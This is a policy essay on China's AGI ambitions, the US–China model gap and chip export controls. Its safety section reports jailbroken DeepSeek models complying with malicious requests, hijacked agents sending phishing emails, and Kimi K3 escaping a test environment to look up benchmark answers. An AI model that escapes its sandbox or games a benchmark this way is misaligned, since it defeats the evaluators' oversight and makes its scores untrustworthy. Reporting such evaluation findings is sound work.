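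Some of the evidence for a state-led race to AGI would exist even if there were no such race. A forum post, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, quotes a visitor to Beijing who reported national plans to build data centers and make chips at home. Both would be useful for almost any AI policy. The military procurement records that Remler examined are good evidence that Chinese commanders want AI, which matters for the military balance. But buying today's models is not an attempt to build AGI.

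### What the company heads want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has the clearest AGI plan. In July 2026 Chinese media published remarks he had apparently made to investors in May. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, but an institution involved in its funding verified the record, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). Liang put AGI ahead of profit, as Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) also reported. In ifeng's account of the meeting, he expects AI that keeps learning as it works, then AI that improves itself and helps people build more advanced AI, and finally robots. He also wanted to narrow the gap with the American frontier to six months or even three, using a fraction of the computing power.

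Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu of Alibaba has called AGI his company's ultimate goal. His reason is that AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry, since he estimates that wages make up half of global economic output.

In September 2026 Wu named recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, as the path to superintelligence (李, 2026, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*). His company, Alibaba, had already tried it, announcing that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month running experiments and diagnosing its own errors without human help (Alibaba, 2026). The 33 rounds it completed, together with other training techniques, raised its score on a widely used index from 40 to 45. Alibaba also plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, up from 2.4 trillion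 (ABC News, 2026, *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*).

Company heads have reasons to exaggerate. Liang was talking to investors, and Wu sells the computing power all this would require. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Chan cites plans by four American companies to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Qian finds that many Chinese researchers believe AGI will need to learn by acting in the physical world, which would take much longer than the months some American executives talk about. Liang is an exception, and his plan looks a lot like the American one.

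Labs can also pursue self-improvement without announcing it. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian also cites a state-backed lab in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The lab presented this as work on AI agents. How often Chinese companies or officials say "AGI" is therefore a poor measure of how fast they are moving.

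Several Chinese companies are pursuing roughly the same goal as the American labs, with far less money, and there is little sign that Beijing has organized them to do it. That offers limited reassurance, since no government organized the American labs either. But Beijing has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, and if it doesn't much care about superintelligence, it might be willing to hold them back.

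### How Chinese labs handle safety

Few leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with almost every malicious request when CAISI used a common jailbreak. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

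CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, and the commerce secretary announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But Britain's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI on a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and the results were also poor. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks, but it was less capable than the best American models. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while they completed 28.5, NIST reported.

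Moonshot was more cautious with the next version. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7%. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

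This was a sacrifice, and it should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because anyone who downloads the weights would have to supply the missing knowledge. But K3 had scored only 33.3%, so the cut removed about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still gave away a much better hacking tool than its last one. Moonshot may also have had regulators in mind, since a week earlier Beijing had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

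Chinese labs have also had trouble keeping control of their models. Constantin notes that K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, the same kind of cheating that led OpenAI's agents to break out. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie has called self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it creates new risks for human oversight. American labs generally test and disclose more, but Chinese labs do not ignore the danger.

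### China's offer to the rest of the world

China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released a plan for US dominance in AI. The Chinese plan called for common safety standards, open-source sharing, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organization for AI.

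A year later, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

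A skeptic would say that the organization exists to extend Chinese influence. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 plan. No major Western democracy has joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and officials who train in China and build on free Chinese models may well come to prefer Chinese standards. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology, which Roytburg interpreted as criticism of American chip controls.

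The skeptic is probably right that China wants influence, but a government can want both influence and safe AI. The organization's purpose is a bigger problem for supporters of a slowdown. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls it an infrastructure and capacity initiative for the Global South. Neither its stated aims nor Xi's assurance in Washington that AI would stay under human control includes a limit on training frontier models. If China accepted limits on DeepSeek or Alibaba, that would be much stronger evidence that it wants to slow down.

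### Does talk of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that Americans who believe China is racing could bring a race about, and there is some evidence for this. Chan says that American chip controls, above all those of 2022 and 2023, sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and pushed its leaders into a drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which he compares to the Manhattan Project. China's leaders were reacting to the controls rather than to American talk of a race, but fear of a race helped to justify the controls.

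On the other hand, China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in 2017, before the current panic. The company heads also have their own reasons, and Wu would want a share of the world's wages whatever American politicians said. What American labs do may matter more than what American politicians say. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers beginning to discuss self-improving AI as American companies made it a priority.

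Talk of a race would do the most damage if it persuaded Beijing to concentrate the country's chips and money on AGI, which it has not done so far. ChinaTalk's essay suggests watching for such a shift and for a change of tone in public statements. The Five-Year Plan's new wording is a small step in this direction. Restrictions on exporting China's best models would be another, and Beijing was reportedly considering them in the summer of 2026, according to Asia Society.

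### Two Soviet precedents

Someone who thinks China is not racing can fairly ask whether the United States is repeating the mistake of the missile gap. In the 1950s, it armed itself against a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Even after satellite photographs had helped expose the mistake, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now visibly behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to catch up.

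The history of biological weapons gives the opposite warning. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty did not require routine inspections, so the Soviet Union could cheat for two decades.

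Even this case involved misjudging a rival. The Americans had stopped, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed it and thought they were in a race.

The public evidence is fairly good at ruling out an enormous Chinese AGI project, but much worse at ruling out a small secret one. A huge data center is hard to hide, whereas a better algorithm or an unreleased model leaves little for an outsider to see. Similarly, satellites could count missiles, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

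## How far ahead the United States is

Outsiders can test the models that Chinese and American companies release, though they might miss a secret Chinese project. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests, and some from how people define "behind".

### Two ways to count the months

The US lead is usually measured as the time since the best American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) also estimated how long Chinese labs will take to reach today's best American level. This forward-looking gap is a forecast, while the backward-looking one can be calculated from past scores.

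A lead in months can mean the time since the United States passed China's current level or the time China will need to reach the current American level. These are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the best American model is 12 points ahead on some scale, and American models have been gaining three points a month while Chinese models gain two. At those rates, the United States passed today's Chinese level four months ago, but China will need six months to reach today's American level.

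scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the usual measure. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the American frontier and extended the trend in Chinese scores until it reached Mythos's estimated level. That gave March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners. Moonshot's own trend gave December 2026, or 8.6 months. Both counts start in April, so from mid-July the remaining waits were a little under eight months and a little over five.

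### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The best-known official estimate came in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Averaging nine percentages would mean little, because ten points on an easy test are worth less than ten on a hard one. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is from the same set of answers. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

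p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It then scaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

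The last step is to match V4 Pro's score to the release date of an American model with a similar score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old.

CAISI's later results were better for China. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

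CAISI has not estimated how many months Kimi K3 is behind the leading American models. It tested K3's hacking ability with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 "significantly below" those models. K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 did complete a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

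### What others have found

Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks into one index with a similar statistical method. In its data on models up to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch separately estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. These scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2, for example, ran from about 149 to 157, which is as wide as that eight-point gap.

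In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI looked only at hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also cautioned that the gap might not keep narrowing, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps it had recorded.

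*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, dated December 3. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the estimate. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out, so an estimate made just before a major Chinese release will always show a larger gap than one made just after.

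A week earlier, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The warning is about how large the gap could become, so it doesn't conflict with Raschka's measurement.

| Estimate | Model | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 on average (4–14) |
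| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |

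The same person made both estimates for Kimi K3 in the same week, yet one is more than three times the other. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese labs are good at. On mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the Intelligence Index gap and projected that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the related index. Dborin had not taken the projection too seriously, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had stayed flat at just under five months.

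### How 2.7% and eight months describe the same spring

In April 2026, shortly before CAISI's report on DeepSeek, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which they prefer.

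Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between the scores means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the predicted votes would not change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

Converting a gap in points to a gap in months requires dividing it by the leader's rate of improvement. If the top American score had been rising by five points a month, a 39-point gap would be a lead of about eight months. The two figures also measure different things. Someone asking for a recipe or a polite email may hardly notice a difference between two models, even if only one of them can finish a long programming job.

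Other percentages have similar problems. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A percentage gap can shrink just because both sides are close to full marks. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96%, both too close to full marks to show an eight-month difference.

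### Tests that outsiders cannot check

CAISI relies partly on unpublished tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. Yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on that index.

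There are good reasons to keep tests secret. Once questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train specifically for the kind of task they contain. V4 Pro did do worse on the unpublished tests, but it did worst of all on a public one:

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
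| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |

CAISI took some steps to limit bias. It chose the set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Its finding, only two months later, that GLM-5.2 was six months behind also makes it less likely that CAISI was determined to show China falling further behind.

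A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, also compared results on private and public tests. Across 17 benchmarks, it found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. So CAISI is probably right that public tests overstate how good Chinese models are, though nobody outside CAISI can confirm by how much. Letting AISI or another foreign institute run PortBench would help measure this.

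### Copied abilities and unreleased models

Some of Chinese models' capabilities may have come from American models. Anthropic says that operators linked to four Chinese companies obtained at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who it says used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about six weeks in spring 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects these figures and notes that nobody has independently verified them. It also acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot distinguish copying from good Chinese engineering. According to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026), by September federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts also saw other explanations for the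 companies' progress.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests how benchmark results could reveal copying. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would pick up programming and general knowledge but little about hacking. K3's results fit this pattern. Its general scores were strong, but it scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, where the leading American models averaged 76%.

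The argument is clever, but the other evidence is mixed. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. According to Constantin's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had trained a version of that model within about three months of K3, and it did far better on the company's own hacking test, so the weakness was not hard to fix.

How a rival gets its AI capabilities matters more to a decision about slowing down than how advanced those capabilities are. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends on copying American models would have less to copy during a pause.

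The measured American lead is too small because it leaves out models that labs are still using only internally. Raschka dates each model from the day it became publicly available, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company's partners did. scaling01 thinks that American labs were holding back their best models partly because of legal uncertainty about dangerous abilities, and that their longer safety testing could hide another month of their lead.

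Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, so this could affect both sides. scaling01 also predicted that talk of China catching up would stop once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 about nine weeks after its release, by Raschka's count.

### Two shocks in Washington

Estimates of the gap tend to influence policy most when a new model contradicts them. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), arguing that DeepSeek's previous model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older and that the episode made chip controls more important. In July 2025, the administration's Action Plan directed CAISI to assess Chinese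 models, which led the US government to publish figures for the gap.

By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. It was a shock because it was so cheap and so few investors had heard of the company. The US lead then recovered for a while, growing from about three points in January 2025 to about nine that November, according to SCSP's estimate from Epoch's chart.

The second shock came on July 16, 2026, with Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was "gone". K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of building web pages, cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and was due to become free to download within days. American officials and executives had been relying on estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had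 seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, and that Washington was now asking whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States.

K3 was a big advance, but the headline was premature. Moonshot chose which 35 benchmarks to publish. Of these, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Within a week, AISI and CAISI found that K3 was far behind at hacking. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release, about a month closer than R1 was.

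Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models that summer but decided against it. The administration focused instead on accusations of copying. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, and warned that the models could take years to remove. The chairs want to keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

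The chairs' concern would remain even if the US lead grew, because companies choose these models for their price and adaptability. For now, a company that switched to an American open-weight model would also get a weaker one. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Do a few months matter?

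A gap of a few months clearly matters for cyber defense. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix software flaws before attackers can download something similar. A few months matter much less to armies, which adopt new systems slowly.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner think a short lead could become decisive because AI will help build better AI. If they are right, there should be signs inside the leading labs that AI is helping with this work.

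Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent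 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He said this in an interview, so the October measurements deserve more weight.

These reports are compatible because OpenAI counted completed tasks, whereas Google looked at how fast its models improved. A lab can automate many small jobs while the slowest steps still limit overall progress. Coming up with good ideas may be one of those steps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

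The gap between public American and Chinese models narrowed during 2026 by two measures. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in May to six in July, and Raschka's gap at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. If automated research were already compounding the American lead, the gap should have widened. The public gap may not show the effect, though, because the best unreleased American models could be increasing their lead and China could be getting some of the gains by copying.

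Faster progress would also make each month of lead matter more. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can handle. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same 4.4-month lead would let closed models handle tasks about 21 times as long.

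If the leader's progress accelerated and the follower's accelerated in the same way 4.4 months later, the lead would still be 4.4 months. The lead would grow only if the leader had something the follower could not get by waiting, most likely a much larger supply of chips.

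## Whether chip export controls preserve the lead

Supporters of staying ahead concentrate on chips because a government can stop a shipment of hardware more easily than an idea. Training also takes more chips every year. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors in 2023, and experts think training a model could take millions by 2030. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else AI requires, including talent, data and electricity. That probably overstates China's position, since American labs also have much more money, but chips are clearly where China is weakest.

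### What the rules restrict

The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export license largely by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Other rules are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools, as the American Action Forum notes. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

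The policy has changed direction several times. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was then two years old. Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

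In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Under the January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department approves sales case by case and caps them at half the volume shipped to American customers. Sellers must certify that the exports will not leave American customers with fewer chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. CNAS (2026) estimates nearly 900,000.

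Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad, because the law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center receiving them will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. The largest AI data center operating in late 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, so a company that stays under the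 limit has far too few to train a frontier model. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license or risk restrictions on future exports.

### Tracing the figures

Anthropic's May paper reported that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are McGuire's upper estimate, which assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, twice as many as in his central case. In the central case, Huawei produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1% by 2027.

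Epoch AI later estimated how many chips Huawei could build with the memory available to it, and also found that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei would make about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's figure reached only 6%.

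Both estimates compare two companies, and each country has other chip designers. For the countries as a whole, Anthropic wrote that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. It attributed this only to "one study". Other estimates range from near parity to almost 50 times, mostly because they count different things:

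| What the estimate compares | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's share of the world's AI computing power | 5 times | AI Futures Project |
| Computing power available if controls tighten | 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Chips made in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | 21–49 times | IFP |
| Chips made in 2026, with unlimited H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 times | IFP |

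The AI Futures Project put China's share of the world's computing power at about 15%, which leaves about 75% for the United States and the rest for other countries. China's share includes chips from earlier years and allows for smuggling. If China could get only the chips it made itself, the American lead would grow well beyond five to one as new chips replaced old ones. But the forecasters expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027, because they assumed smuggling would continue and Chinese production would grow.

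They also estimated that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones did in 2025. By those estimates, spending accounts for more of the gap than price does. However, McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. Chan blames both the controls and a shortage of capital. If capital is the larger problem, loosening the controls would help China less than McGuire fears.

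DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Premier Li Qiang have both publicly called chip export controls China's biggest constraint in AI, according to CFR. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". People who want subsidies from Beijing or relief from Washington have a reason to complain, so Chinese labs' actions are better evidence. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

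### Smuggling and stockpiles

China has also obtained many chips and parts that the controls were supposed to keep out. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to US officials and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek used banned chips to train what was, as of May, its latest model. House Democrats have asked for records on how the Commerce Department handled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

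Huawei's chips have depended on foreign parts. McGuire writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly 3 million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the ban took effect. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and half will use a slower kind.

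The controls may therefore have had less effect so far than they will have from 2027. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide would raise that to only about 11%.

McGuire calculates that importing 3 million finished Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. A few large leaks of Nvidia chips, or a generous licensing policy, could therefore undo much of what the restrictions on chipmaking achieve.

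### Can a model lead shrink while a chip lead grows?

By some measures, the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during 2026 even as Nvidia pulled further ahead of Huawei. Smuggled and rented chips explain some of the narrowing, and distillation may explain more.

Chinese labs have had to make better use of the chips they have. The Internet Governance Project (2026) counts this as one of three weaknesses in the controls, along with China's investment in its own chips and the resentment of countries with restricted access. It also notes that the debate has shifted from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

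Anthropic replies that efficiency gains do not replace computing power, because labs need computing power to run the experiments that produce those gains. An efficient method is also more useful to a lab with more chips, but only if that lab learns the method. American labs can use many of DeepSeek's methods because DeepSeek publishes them. They keep more of their own methods secret, though copying and leaks reduce the advantage this gives them.

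This evidence does not show what would have happened without the controls. Chinese labs might have caught up completely, or they might have had too little money to buy many more chips. There is strong evidence that the controls reduce China's supply of computing power. There is much weaker evidence about how many months they add to the US lead, and so far they have not increased it.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

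Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China helps the United States. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also build their work around its software, CUDA, which makes switching expensive. A ban, he argued, forces them to switch. They then find and fix faults in Huawei's competing software, and Huawei can sell the improved product at home and abroad.

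Nvidia's software became so good partly because leading labs pushed it to its limits and exposed its problems, and Epoch thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. But Epoch finds that Huawei's software is still years behind and that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Even so, Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware.

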